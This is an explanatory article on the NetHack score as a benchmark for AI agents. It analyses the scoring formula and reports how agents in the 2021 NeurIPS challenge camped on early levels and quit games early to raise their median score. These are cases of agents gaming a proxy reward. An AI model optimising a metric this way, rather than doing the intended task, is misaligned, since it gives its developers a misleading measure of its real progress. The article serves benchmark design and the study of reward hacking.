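# NetHack's score as a measure of AI agents: why it rewards staying on early levels, and what benchmark designers use instead

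## NetHack and its use as a test of AI agents

NetHack is a free computer game, first released in 1987, in which the player guides one character through a dungeon of monsters, traps and treasure. It is turn-based and takes place on a grid, which the standard display shows as letters and symbols in a text terminal. The program generates a new dungeon for every game. People often need years of practice to win even once.

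Researchers have widely used NetHack to test AI agents since *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced software that lets a program play the game. An agent here is a program that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Much of the research has compared agents by their in-game score, the running total of points that NetHack keeps. This is convenient but open to doubt, because a character can collect points by killing weak monsters near the entrance, which does little to win the game.

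### The rules

The character starts on the top floor and has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom. As Ryan, Khan and Wilson explain in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (2026), the character must descend to a level named Moloch's Sanctum, take the Amulet from the high priest there and carry it back up. Leaving the dungeon with the Amulet takes the character to the Elemental Planes. From there the character must reach the Astral Plane, find the high altar of the right god and offer the Amulet on it. The god then makes the character an immortal demigod. Players call this ascending and call a win an ascension. The journey covers more than 50 levels and includes a separate quest and a hunt for several special items. Küttler and colleagues put an expert's winning game at tens of thousands of turns and an average one at hundreds of thousands, which can mean several days of play.

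Death in NetHack is permanent. Players can save a game to take a break, but the rules do not allow them to return to an earlier point after a mistake. After dying, they start again at the top of a new dungeon with a new character. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the Go-Explore system succeeded by memorising the actions that led back to promising situations and exploring onward from them. That method fails in NetHack because the same situation almost never comes up twice. When Küttler and colleagues trained agents on a small fixed set of dungeons, the agents did well on those and poorly on unfamiliar ones. The gap became narrow only with 1,000 or more training dungeons.

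Characters also have to eat, or they eventually starve. The screen shows their hunger status, from Satiated down to Fainting. They can find food around the dungeon and eat the corpses of many monsters they kill, though some corpses are rotten or poisonous. Hunger therefore limits how long a character can stay in one place. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), a report on a competition between agents, found that starvation killed a great many of the entrants' characters. It says that staying on the upper levels had probably contributed, since a character who does not explore can easily run out of food.

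Each character has one of thirteen roles, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing the role because the roles are far from equal. Raymond, in *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace*, the manual that comes with the game, says that Valkyries are strong and hardy and that Monks fight as well without weapons as with them. Tourists start with gold, food, some maps and an expensive camera. Küttler and colleagues trained agents by the same method for four characters, and their average scores were 748 for the Monk, 573 for the Valkyrie, 314 for the Wizard and 11 for the Tourist. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) reports that most later work on trained agents has used the Monk, and that its own agents scored much lower as Rangers and Archeologists.

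The word "level" has two meanings in NetHack. A dungeon level is one floor of the dungeon, numbered by depth from 1 at the entrance. An experience level is the character's rank, which rises as the character earns experience points, mostly by killing monsters. A character with a higher experience level fights better and can survive more damage.

Dungeon level and experience level often rise together, but they don't have to. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes an agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, that dug straight down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1. It soon had only 3 of its 18 hit points (how much damage a character can take) left, prayed for help when the game does not grant it, and died. Some human players deliberately keep their experience level low early in the game, because characters with higher experience levels meet stronger monsters.

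### The layout of the dungeon

Each game has different levels arranged in the same overall plan. The main trunk, the Dungeons of Doom, is 25 to 29 levels deep, according to NetHackWiki's *Dungeons of Doom*. It ends at the Castle, and Gehennom, where the Amulet is, lies below. Certain places appear in every game within a known range of depths, and players usually reach several of them on the way to winning. Four of these landmarks matter most for research on agents.

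The entrance to the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that also leads downward, is on dungeon level 2, 3 or 4. A settlement called Minetown is partway down the Mines. In the main dungeon, the Oracle, who sells advice, is on a level between 5 and 9. The level just below the Oracle's always has a second staircase going up, which leads to Sokoban, a branch of four levels in which the character solves puzzles by pushing boulders. Medusa's Island is much deeper, between levels 21 and 28, and the Castle comes after it.

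Counting every branch, a NetHack dungeon can have up to 81 levels, according to NetHackWiki's *Mazes of Menace*. The Mines and Sokoban branches do not lead to the Amulet, so dungeon level, which measures depth, only roughly tracks progress toward a win. A character on dungeon level 6 may be on the main route or partway down the Mines. In Sokoban, the level number falls as the character advances, because the branch climbs.

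### The NetHack Learning Environment and its seven tasks

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE), released in 2020, came from Facebook AI Research and four universities. It runs NetHack 3.6.6 with the rules unchanged. At every step it gives the agent the visible map, the character's statistics, the latest message and the inventory, and the agent replies with one of 93 actions, which cover what a human player can do from the keyboard. Meta AI's announcement of the release, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), reports that agents can train for hundreds of millions of steps a day on a single high-end graphics processor. This speed matters because agents that learn by trial and error may need billions of steps.

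Küttler and colleagues would consider NetHack solved when an agent won ten games in a row, in dungeons it had not seen before, with its character's role, race, gender and moral alignment drawn at random. They believed this was out of reach for machine learning "in the foreseeable future", so they defined seven smaller tasks, each with its own numerical reward, to measure progress in the meantime. Meta AI described these tasks as "only proxy tasks".

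| Task | What the agent has to do | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Find the stairs down to the next level | 100 for reaching them within 1,000 steps |
| Pet | Reach the stairs together with the character's starting pet | 100, if the pet is next to the character |
| Eat | Find food and eat it | Each gain in nutrition |
| Gold | Collect gold | The amount collected |
| Scout | See as much of the dungeon as possible | 1 for each newly seen square of the map |
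| Score | Raise the in-game score | Each increase in the score |
| Oracle | Find the Oracle | 1,000 on arrival |

The first agents, trained for a billion steps each, found the stairs in 50% to 80% of games, depending on the role. Apart from one lucky Valkyrie, none of them found the Oracle, because finding it requires going down several staircases and often searching whole levels.

Küttler and colleagues recommended the score task for comparing agents in general. They called the score a "sensible proxy" for gradual progress because it depends on how deep the character has gone, how many enemies it has killed, how much gold it has collected and what it has learned about magical items. But they doubted that training an agent to maximise the score would be enough to solve the game, and noted that expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low.

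Later work has followed this recommendation. The 2021 competition ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score, and since no entry won the game, the score decided the order. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains its agents mainly on the score task, but also reports a separate measure of progress, on the grounds that the score does not always match progress toward winning.

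### The kinds of agent

Four kinds of program have played NetHack in this research, and they come by their behaviour in different ways.

Symbolic bots follow rules that people wrote by hand. The best known is AutoAscend, which won the 2021 competition. In the report by Hambro and colleagues, its programmers described it as a collection of strategies that can interrupt one another. The bot stops exploring to fight when a monster appears, and stops fighting to heal when the character is badly hurt. In a fight, it scores each of 34 possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Older bots had even won the game. *LuckyMera* (2023) names BotHack as the first and describes it as relying mostly on an exploit that no longer works. BotHack built up a very strong character by creating and killing large numbers of monsters called black puddings before going on. A second bot, SWAGGINZZZ,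 won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, which the developers soon made impossible.

Reinforcement learning agents start with no knowledge of the game. Such an agent is usually a neural network that tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. What it learns depends heavily on what the researchers reward, which in NetHack has usually been the increase in score from one step to the next. Some entries in 2021 mixed this approach with hand-written rules. The team RAPH, for example, trained a network to fight and wrote rules for nearly everything else.

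A cloned agent is also a neural network, but it learns by copying recorded play, a method called behavioural cloning. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) modified AutoAscend to record which strategy it was following at each moment, then trained networks on the resulting games. Pure cloning uses no reward, so the score can influence a cloned agent only through the researchers' choice of player to copy. If they copy a bot because it scores well, the network will tend to reproduce whatever the bot does to score well.

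Language-model agents choose their actions using a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. A surrounding program usually converts the screen into text for the model and the model's replies into keystrokes. The model usually starts with a lot of information about NetHack because players have written so much about it, but this has not translated directly into good play. A model may describe a particular monster correctly and then choose actions in a fight that contradict the description. Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2024) presented NetPlay in *Playing NetHack with LLMs* and describe it as the first language-model agent to play NetHack without any training on it. Kenny reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026) that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra won the game on September 21, 2026, the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

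### The score as a proxy measure

A proxy measure is an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the quality one wants to measure. In NetHack, that quality is the ability to win. Wins are easy to detect, but as Dharna, Lu and colleagues point out in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), they are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Win counts also could not distinguish between agents while every agent had zero.

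Researchers have used the NetHack score both to compare finished agents and as a reward for training them, and an error in the score matters more in training. A slightly wrong measure may put some agents in the wrong order in a comparison, but using it as a reward changes what the agents do, because training favours any behaviour that raises the score, intended or not. Dharna and colleagues treat the NetHack score as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

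The eating task shows the problem on a small scale. It is meant to get agents to feed themselves so that they survive. Monks and Tourists start with food in their packs, and agents playing them can collect reward immediately by eating all of it, at some risk of choking to death. The Valkyrie starts with less food, so agents playing it had to learn to hunt, and they survived longer than agents playing the other roles.

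Hambro and colleagues thought that a higher score generally means a better player, in the sense of one closer to being able to win, though they noted exceptions. One reason to expect this is that a character who cannot fight or find food dies early with few points. But characters can reach similar places with very different totals. The Claude agent that died on dungeon level 11 at experience level 1 had 576 points. The deepest of the Monks trained in 2020 also reached dungeon level 11, but at experience level 7 and with 4,260 points. The Monk was better equipped to survive there, so its higher score probably does reflect a stronger position, although neither character was anywhere near winning. A score of 4,260 would be much harder to interpret if a character had earned it without leaving the first few levels.

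## How the score is added up, and why staying on early levels pays

NetHack awards many more points for killing monsters than for going deeper, so a character with enough time can build up several thousand points near the entrance. Staying there works best for characters of middling strength. Very weak and very strong characters both score higher by going down, for different reasons.

### The formula

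The program keeps a running total during play and adjusts it when the game ends. The NLE uses version 3.6.6, and the copy of its source code that DragonFly BSD hosts contains the final calculation. For a character who dies, it comes to:

score = 4 × experience points earned + 50 × (D − 1) + 1,000 × B + 0.9 × gold gained + small bonuses

Here D is the deepest dungeon level the character reached, and B is the number of levels it reached beyond level 20, up to a maximum of 10.

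The factor of four comes from a line of code that adds four points to the score for each experience point a character earns. NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c* reproduces the line from an older version of the game, and NetHackWiki's description of scoring gives the same factor. Experience level and score don't always change together. A potion of gain level raises the character's experience level without adding the matching points to the score, and a monster that drains a level takes away experience points without lowering the score.

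The game adds 50 points for each new level below the first. It counts the deepest level the character has reached, so each depth counts only once and climbing back up doesn't lower the score. A level in the Gnomish Mines is worth as much as a level at the same depth on the route to the Amulet. Each new level from 21 to 30 adds an extra 1,000 points.

Each gold piece the character has at the end, beyond the starting amount, is worth one point, and the game removes a tenth of these points if the character dies. Buying armour or paying a priest for protection therefore lowers the score, even when it makes the character more likely to win.

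The small bonuses are mostly for learning things. A character gets 10 points for identifying a potion by drinking it or a scroll by reading it, and 80 points for reading its first novel. A first major consultation with the Oracle earns 210 points plus 21 per experience level, or 378 points at experience level 8.

Winning raises the total much more. If the character still has its original moral alignment when it offers the Amulet, the game doubles the score. If it converted to another alignment and then used a magic helmet to switch back, the game multiplies the score by 1.5. A character who wins under a different alignment gets no multiplier. The game then adds the value of any amulets and gems the character is carrying, two and a half times the value of its artifacts (unique magical items), and the hit points of any pets beside it. *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4* lists nearly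 the same terms for that older version, but every win doubled the score.

Players have long had simpler descriptions of the scoring. The game's manual page, as published by Arch Linux, gives a rough score of the gold found plus four times the experience points, and leaves out depth. The guidebook's scoring chapter, *10. Scoring*, mentions depth after experience and loot, which seems about the right order of importance for most games.

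### What a kill is worth

The experience points for a kill depend mainly on the monster's level, which measures its strength and is separate from the dungeon level. According to NetHackWiki's *Experience points*, killing a monster of level L earns 1 + L² experience points, plus bonuses for such things as good armour, speed and dangerous attacks. For example, a monster that fights with a weapon is worth 5 more points, one that casts spells is worth 10 more, and any monster of level 9 or higher is worth 50 more.

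A monster's value rises roughly with the square of its level. Before bonuses, a level 2 monster is worth 5 experience points, a level 4 monster 17, and a level 8 monster 65.

The table applies this rule to four monsters that characters often meet early on and to a much stronger one, the black pudding. The levels of the first four come from Christman's *Experience value of monsters*, which lists them for an early version of the game. Individual monsters can be a little above or below their standard level.

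| Monster | Level | Experience points | Points of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newt | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gnome | 1 | 1 + 1 + 5 for its weapon = 7 | 28 |
| Dwarf | 2 | 1 + 4 + 5 for its weapon = 10 | 40 |
| Gnome lord | 3 | 1 + 9 + 5 for its weapon = 15 | 60 |
| Black pudding | 10 | 1 + 100 + 80 in bonuses = 181 | 724 |

The black pudding's bonuses are 50 for its high level, 20 for the corrosive damage of its two attacks, and 10 for a bite that can do at least 24 points of damage. The monster entry *black pudding* lists its level and attacks.

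Christman's own values for weak monsters are higher, at 13 experience points for a gnome, because of a bug in the old code. According to NetHackWiki, the code checked the wrong variable and so added the monster's level again for attacks that should have earned nothing, including attacks the monster did not have. The newer version's rule does not add these points.

An unusually large bonus gives the character 1,000 extra experience points for killing a sea monster that can drown them, unless they have magical breathing. Killing a single giant eel therefore adds more than 4,000 points to the score, as much as reaching 80 new dungeon levels would.

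### Kills against depth

A character who goes from the entrance to dungeon level 10 earns 9 × 50 = 450 points for depth. Reaching experience level 8 takes 1,280 experience points, which add 4 × 1,280 = 5,120 points to the score if they all come from killing monsters, more than eleven times as much. At the ordinary rate of 50 points per level, a character would have to descend about 102 levels to earn that many points, and no NetHack dungeon is that deep.

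Reaching one new dungeon level adds 50 points, and killing two gnomes adds 56. A character could reach experience level 8 by killing 183 gnomes, which would add about 5,100 points. That would take a long time, but the character would not have to go anywhere dangerous. For comparison, AutoAscend's median score when it won the 2021 competition was about 5,300.

In the results that Küttler and colleagues reported for their first trained agents, depth made up a smaller share of the score as scores rose. Their Wizards averaged 314 points and dungeon level 3.5, so depth accounted for about 125 points, or 40% of the total. The Monks averaged 748 points and level 5.4, which puts the share at about 29%. The highest-scoring of the Monks' last 1,000 games ended on dungeon level 9 with 4,408 points, of which 400, or 9%, came from depth. A score difference between two agents with several thousand points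 each is therefore more likely to reflect how much they killed than how far they went, though a difference of a few hundred points between two weak agents may well reflect depth.

The researchers also trained Monks on the scout task, which rewards seeing new parts of the dungeon. These agents reached dungeon level 5.3 on average, as deep as the Monks trained on the score, but scored far lower, at 372 points. Küttler and colleagues suggest that the scout agents avoided fights, which kept their experience level low and the monsters they met weak.

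Going deeper adds a lot to the score only beyond level 20. A character earns a total of 950 points for reaching level 20, 2,000 for level 21 and 11,450 for level 30. The larger bonus starts at about the depth of Medusa's Island. Among the highest-scoring games that Küttler and colleagues listed, the deepest ended on level 12.

Even a win does not guarantee a high score. The lowest possible score for a winning game in version 3.6 is 12,200, according to NetHackWiki. In the shallowest possible dungeon, the Amulet is on level 45, and reaching it is worth 44 × 50 + 10,000 = 12,200 points. A player who scores no other points, and does not win under the original alignment, ends with exactly that total, slightly less than the points for killing 436 gnomes.

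Very few people have won with so low a score. It requires killing almost nothing, gaining strength in ways that earn no points, and dropping all gold and valuables before the end. Players generally regard low-scoring wins as more prestigious than high-scoring ones because the player won with less. Ordinary wins score much higher. Küttler and colleagues report that winning scores on a large public server ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. In practice the score separates most human winners from players who stay near the entrance, but it is much less reliable for comparing agents that are all far from winning.

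### When going down pays

Agents score more points from killing monsters than from descending, but this alone doesn't make it a good idea to stay near the entrance, because monsters on deeper levels are worth more. They are also more dangerous. A simple model shows how the extra points compare with the extra danger.

Suppose a character stays on one level, earns r points per turn on average, and has a probability h of dying on each turn. Call its expected future score V. On the next turn it earns r on average, and with probability 1 − h it survives and its expected future score is again V. So V = r + (1 − h)V, which gives V = r/h. A character that earns half a point per turn and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying on each turn can expect another 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500 points.

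Now suppose the character can go down one level and stay there. It gets 50 points for the new depth and then earns r2 per turn with a risk of h2, compared with r1 and h1 on its present level. Going down raises its expected score only if

50 + r2/h2 > r1/h1

The 50 points can determine whether going down raises the expected score when the expected totals are very small, but they hardly matter when the totals are in the thousands. With totals that large, going down raises the expected score only if the rate of earning points rises by a larger factor than the risk of death. The numbers in this table are invented to show the possible cases, not measured from any agent.

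| Character | Expected score if it stays | Expected score if it goes down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 points per turn, 1 in 200 risk: 40 | 0.2 points per turn, 1 in 100 risk: 50 + 20 = 70 | Go down |
| Middling | 0.5 points per turn, 1 in 5,000 risk: 2,500 | 1 point per turn, 1 in 1,000 risk: 50 + 1,000 = 1,050 | Stay |
| Strong | 0.5 points per turn, 1 in 50,000 risk: 25,000 | 1 point per turn, 1 in 40,000 risk: 50 + 40,000 = 40,050 | Go down |

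The weak character will soon die on any level, so it should descend and collect the points for depth while it can. The middling character is fairly safe where it is. Descending would double its points per turn but multiply its risk of dying by five. It would need almost 2.5 points per turn on the new level to come out ahead, so it should stay. The strong character gets the same doubling for only a small increase in risk, so it should descend.

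An agent can therefore have less reason to explore as it improves. A weak agent that becomes middling by learning to survive near the entrance stands to lose more points by leaving. It would have to become much better still before going deeper was again the better way to score.

It is safe to assume that deeper monsters are worth more experience points and are more dangerous. According to Christman, the maximum difficulty of a newly created monster is the average of the dungeon level and the character's experience level. For a character at experience level 8, that is 5 on dungeon level 2 and 9 on dungeon level 10. More difficult monsters are worth far more experience. In the early version that Christman describes, a gnome was worth 13 points, a troll 95 and a black dragon 521, so a player who can reliably kill dragons has little reason to spend time on gnomes.

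The model leaves out that a character who stays near the entrance gains experience levels, which changes both r and h even on a single dungeon level. Some early fighting is also good play because it prepares the character for what comes later. People who want to win therefore do it too, but they stop when they are strong enough to move on. A player who cares only about the score should stay for as long as doing so gives a higher score by the sum above, which can be much longer.

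The model also does not predict what an agent will learn. Küttler and colleagues trained agents to play Tourists with their basic method. The agents averaged 11 points and rarely left the first level, although characters this weak ought to go down, and one staircase would have earned them 50 points. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations, the Tourists averaged 219 points and dungeon level 2.6.

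#### Hunger

A character near the entrance can expect another 5,000 turns only if it doesn't run out of food first. If it has food for T turns and finds no more, its expected score from staying falls from r/h to (r/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^T). For the middling character with food for 2,000 turns, that is 824 points instead of 2,500. With the same food on the deeper level, its expected score is 865 points, or 915 with the bonus for depth, so going down is now slightly better.

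But the character could also stay near the entrance until its food is nearly gone and then hurry down. It has a 67% chance of surviving 2,000 turns there. If it could then descend five levels before dying, it would earn another 250 points. That adds about 168 to its expected score, bringing it to 992, which is higher than under either of the other plans. Hunger may therefore only delay the descent, and an agent's final dungeon level may reflect only a rush downstairs at the end of the game.

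Real characters can usually stretch their food by eating what they kill, so the limit is not fixed. Starvation still ended 4 of the 20 games that Küttler and colleagues list, which are the five highest-scoring games for each of the four characters they trained with the exploration bonus. One of the characters that starved was a Monk with 2,718 points on dungeon level 6.

#### The chance of winning

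The formula's biggest reward is doubling the score for a win, but it matters only if the character has a real chance of winning. On average, the doubling adds about the probability of a win multiplied by the score at that point. For an agent with 10,000 points and a 1 in 1,000 chance, that is 10 points, less than it would get for killing one gnome. For a player who would have 200,000 points and wins half the time, it is 100,000 points.

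For years, it was reasonable to treat any NLE agent's chance of winning as zero. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, an ICLR blog post published before GPT-6 Astra's win, found that no approach had made significant progress toward completing the game.

A player who can win still has a reason to kill weak monsters for points. Winning doubles the whole score, including those points, so for a player who is sure to win, each gnome killed beforehand is worth 56 points instead of 28. A player who is strong enough to win and wants the highest possible score should put off winning for as long as it is safe and worthwhile to keep killing.

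### The score as a training reward

In the NLE's score task, the reward is the change in the score, so killing a newt gives 4 and reaching a new dungeon level gives 50. The rewards over a game add up to the points gained, so an agent that maximises their sum is maximising its score.

The environment also subtracts 0.001 from the reward whenever an action does not make game time pass, such as walking into a wall or moving around in a menu. This penalty discourages useless keystrokes, but an agent would have to make 50,000 of them to cancel out the reward for one new level. It does not discourage camping, because waiting in place makes game time pass and so is not penalized.

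Researchers often alter rewards before training on them, which can change which behavior earns the most reward. Küttler and colleagues replaced each reward r with tanh(r/100), which keeps small rewards nearly proportional and large ones below 1. This is a common way to stop rare, very large rewards from making training unstable.

| Event | Change in score | Reward after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
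| Killing a newt | 4 | 0.04 |
| Killing a gnome | 28 | 0.27 |
| Reaching a new level, down to level 20 | 50 | 0.46 |
| Killing a black pudding | 724 | 1.00 |
| Reaching level 21 | 1,050 | 1.00 |

Killing a black pudding is worth as much as killing 26 gnomes in the game's own score, but fewer than four after the adjustment. Reaching level 21 normally earns 21 times as many points as reaching level 20, but only about twice as many after the adjustment. High-value monsters are the main reason for a strong player to go deeper, and the adjustment removes most of their extra value. An agent trained on the adjusted score therefore has more reason to prefer many small kills than a human player with the same goal.

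Discounting changes the calculation in the other direction. Reinforcement learning researchers usually make an agent value later rewards less by multiplying each reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Küttler and colleagues used 0.999 for the game's rewards in their runs with the exploration bonus. At that rate, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

If g is this discount factor and each step takes one turn, the expected future score becomes r/(1 − g(1 − h)). For a discount factor of 0.999 and a small h, this is close to r/(h + 0.001). Discounting therefore has the same effect as an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on every turn, on every level. This matters most for a character who is otherwise safe. The middling character's 2,500 points from staying shrink to 417 and its 1,050 from going down to 550, so going down becomes the better choice. This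 example leaves out the tanh adjustment, which would favor staying.

Discounting does not solve the problem, because it reduces the value of long-term safety and also of distant rewards that could give an agent good reason to go deeper. With a discount factor of 0.999, a full 10,000-point bonus for reaching level 30 after 10,000 steps would be worth less than half a point at the start. Expert wins take tens of thousands of turns, so the reward for winning would be even smaller relative to the points for killing a nearby newt. The agent may leave the first level sooner, but only for rewards within the next few thousand steps.

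Two groups of researchers can therefore both train on "the NetHack score" and give their agents quite different reasons to stay or go.

### A score without a ceiling

The formula sets no limit on the number of kills, so the score is limited only by the largest number the computer can store. One player, Berry, reached that number in a tournament, winning the game with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points. According to NetHackWiki, Berry used a bug that created extra gold whenever a character brought a statue containing gold to life. Berry could repeat this as often as necessary.

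Totals this large also caused a problem, because a number too large for its storage can wrap around and become negative. NetHackWiki's *Leaked development version* lists a fix, but according to the wiki's *Integer overflow* page, the fix relies on behaviour that the programming language does not define, so it may not always work.

The score's lack of an upper limit also affects how researchers should summarise results, because one game can distort the average. Küttler and colleagues asked for the average score over 1,000 games. If an agent scored 1,000 points in 999 of those games and 10 million in the other, its average would be 10,999, which is far from its score in any game. Its median would still be 1,000. But the median would be inflated too if the agent stayed on early levels to collect points in most of its games.

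Pudding farming was the best-known way to create an unlimited supply of kills. A black pudding splits in two when a character hits it with an iron weapon. According to NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming*, players would divide one pudding repeatedly before killing any of the copies. Experts could fill whole levels with puddings, and some, including BotHack's programmers, automated the process.

Most players who farmed black puddings did so for reasons other than the score. NetHackWiki's *Black pudding* explains that in the versions where farming worked, dead puddings left ordinary corpses, which characters could sacrifice to their gods, and sometimes dropped useful items. But under the old rules, each kill also added 221 experience points, or 884 points of score, and the hundredth was worth as much as the first. The function that calculated the value of a kill received the number of such monsters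 killed so far but didn't use it.

Version 3.6.0 changed this in two ways. Dead puddings now leave globs of pudding in place of ordinary corpses and items, which removed most of the reason to farm them. The game also pays less and less for killing copies of a monster or monsters that have come back to life:

| Number of that kind killed so far | Share of the normal experience points |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | All |
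| 21 to 40 | 1/2 |
| 41 to 80 | 1/4 |
| 81 to 120 | 1/8 |
| 121 to 180 | 1/16 |
| 181 to 240 | 1/32 |
| 241 or more | 1/64 |

Killing 240 copied puddings would earn about 174,000 points at the current full value of 724 each. The reductions lower that to about 37,000. After that, each additional pudding adds only about 12 points, as much as killing three newts. The same rule weakened other tricks, such as repeatedly turning Medusa to stone and reviving her, which NetHackWiki describes as a formerly easy source of experience points.

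The score still has no ceiling, because even the smallest reward is at least one experience point and a player can keep collecting it. More importantly for AI agents, the reductions apply only to copied and revived monsters. Ordinary newts and gnomes keep appearing on the early levels while a character waits there, and the 200th gnome killed is worth the same 28 points as the first.

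## The 2021 NetHack Challenge, where agents were ranked by score

The 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, offered $20,000 in prizes for programs that played NetHack. No program won the game, so the in-game score alone determined the ranking. The contest is therefore close to a natural experiment in what people build when they are ranked by score, though it has no comparison group because nobody ran a second contest that ranked the same entrants another way.

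### The rules of the contest

Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) invited agents that could either win NetHack reliably or score as high as possible, and called the second "the more likely scenario". It also encouraged entrants to build the contest's ranking rule into their agents' training.

According to the organisers' report by Hambro and colleagues, 483 entrants registered and made 631 submissions over 144 days. During the development phase, each submission played 512 games. Seventeen entrants went on to the test phase, where they could submit up to three agents each. Every agent in that phase played 4,096 games. The software rotated the character's role, race, gender and moral alignment, so nobody could specialise in strong characters such as the Valkyrie.

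The challenge ranked agents by number of wins, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent won any of the more than half a million evaluation games, so the median score determined the ranking.

The rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* also limited each game to 1,000,000 steps or 30 minutes, and required all 4,096 test games to finish within 24 hours. The system stopped any game in which the agent had not passed 1,000 points after 50,000 steps. An agent kept the points it had when a game stopped.

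### The organisers' case for the score

Hambro and colleagues argue that a higher score generally goes with better play. They cite a sample of 20,000 winning games by human players, which averaged 6.98 million points, against a minimum of 12,200 for a win. They note an exception for expert players who try to win with as few points as possible.

These figures show that people who win usually have very high scores. For the contest, it mattered whether an agent with 5,000 points was closer to winning than one with 2,000. A sample of winning games can't show this, because no winning game ends with so few points. Winners also survive for tens of thousands of turns and kill much stronger monsters, so they would collect a lot of points however they played the first few levels.

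Low scores are easier to interpret against a larger set of games that includes losses. In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) collected about 1.5 million games that some 48,000 people had played on a public server. The median score was 836 and the mean was 127,218. About 22,000 of the games, or 1.5%, were wins. If those wins also averaged 6.98 million points, they supplied about 80% of all the points in the collection. The mean therefore mostly reflects a small number of wins. The median would be the same even if every winner had scored only 12,200.

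The same researchers recorded about 110,000 games by AutoAscend, the bot that won the contest. Its median score of 5,422 was more than six times the human median and put it in the top 7% of the server's players. But the human players won about 1 game in 69, while AutoAscend won none in the test phase, where a finalist could play 12,288 games. At the human rate, that many games would produce nearly 180 wins.

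This comparison somewhat understates the score's value as a measure, because the human games came from players of very different ability. Experts probably produced most of the wins, while many casual players died early and pulled the median down. Among players who had at least once scored above the "Beginner" range, which ends at 2,000 points for most roles, AutoAscend still ranked in the top 15% by median score, although it never won a game in the contest. At this level, a higher score probably means that a character fights better or survives longer, but it is weak evidence that the player is closer to winning.

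### What the agents did

Many entrants made their agents camp, or deliberately stay on the first levels to collect points from weak monsters. According to the NetHack Challenge's results page, camping undoubtedly helped the weakest roles, such as the Tourist and the Healer, but could not lead to a win.

Hambro and colleagues thought that the first- and third-placed neural entries were confining their play to dungeon level 1, judging by how often the entries' characters visited each level. The characters sometimes turned up on deeper levels, but this can happen by accident when a character falls through a hole or gets teleported. RAPH, the first-placed neural entry, combined a trained fighting network with hand-written rules. Its programmers wrote that fighting accounted for most of the score.

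Hambro and colleagues also saw signs that RAPH and the second-placed symbolic bot ended games early, once their score had passed a certain value. Quitting was the most common recorded ending for both, at 46% of RAPH's games and 44% of the other bot's. The figure for AutoAscend was 34%, although Hambro and colleagues do not name it as one of the agents that stopped on purpose. Some of the recorded quits may be games that hit a time or step limit.

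Quitting early is better evidence of playing for the score than camping near the entrance is. A player who wants to win may also camp there to build up a character, but would have no reason to abandon one that was doing well. By quitting, an agent with no real chance of winning lost only the points it might still have earned, and it had more time for its remaining games. Time was a concern, since some finalists did not complete all 4,096 games, according to the report.

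Camping left characters short of food. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the character was unconscious from hunger when it died, whatever the cause of death. The figures for the second- and third-placed symbolic bots were 18% and 29%. AutoAscend's characters fainted from hunger at some point in 93% of games, partly because of the bot's rules for eating. It ate fresh corpses when it could and food from its pack when the character was hungry. If it had neither, it waited until the character was fainting and then prayed, at most once every 500 turns.

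### How the median encouraged caution

An agent's median score depends on how many games end above or below it, and hardly at all on how far above or below they end. Suppose the median is 5,000. If a Valkyrie game ends with 100,000 points instead of 11,000, the median stays the same. If a Tourist game ends with 5,500 instead of 2,500, the median rises slightly because one more game finishes above 5,000.

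Strong characters usually scored above an agent's overall median already, so entrants had more to gain by improving the weak ones. Hambro and colleagues say this incentive was strong and that many strategies catered to it directly. Kakao Brain, which came second in the neural category, trained separate agents for the Healer, Ranger, Rogue, Tourist and Wizard, and used one general agent for the other eight roles. A weak character often has the best chance of a respectable score if it stays on the early levels, where the monsters are weaker.

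The median also discouraged taking risks with any character. Suppose an agent can reliably get 5,000 points by staying on level 1. If it goes down instead, it gets 1,000 points nine times out of ten and 100,000 points the other time. These numbers are invented, but rare deep runs did sometimes score as high as 100,000. Going down gives a mean of 10,900 points but a median of only 1,000. The agent would rank higher by staying, because the contest used the mean only to break ties in the median.

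Ranking by the mean would have given entrants credit for those rare successes and less reason to quit a game that was going well. It would not have removed the incentive to camp, because characters of middling strength can have a higher expected score near the entrance. The median was a sensible way to encourage what the organisers wanted, which was agents that could play every role reasonably well. Most of the trouble came from using the in-game score.

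### AutoAscend

AutoAscend won with a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times RAPH's. Jeurissen and colleagues say its general plan was to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reached experience level 8, then descend quickly.

The bot could strengthen its character considerably. Its code documentation, *AutoAscend*, lists a strategy for obtaining Excalibur, a powerful sword, by dipping an ordinary long sword into a fountain. The bot could also sacrifice monster corpses on an altar in the hope of receiving a special weapon. Human players use the same methods to prepare for the deeper levels, so the plan as a whole was not just a trick for raising the score.

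But many of the bot's characters never finished preparing to leave level 1. Reaching experience level 8 by killing monsters adds 5,120 points, which is very close to the bot's median score. This suggests that around half of its games ended before the character was ready to leave, or soon afterwards.

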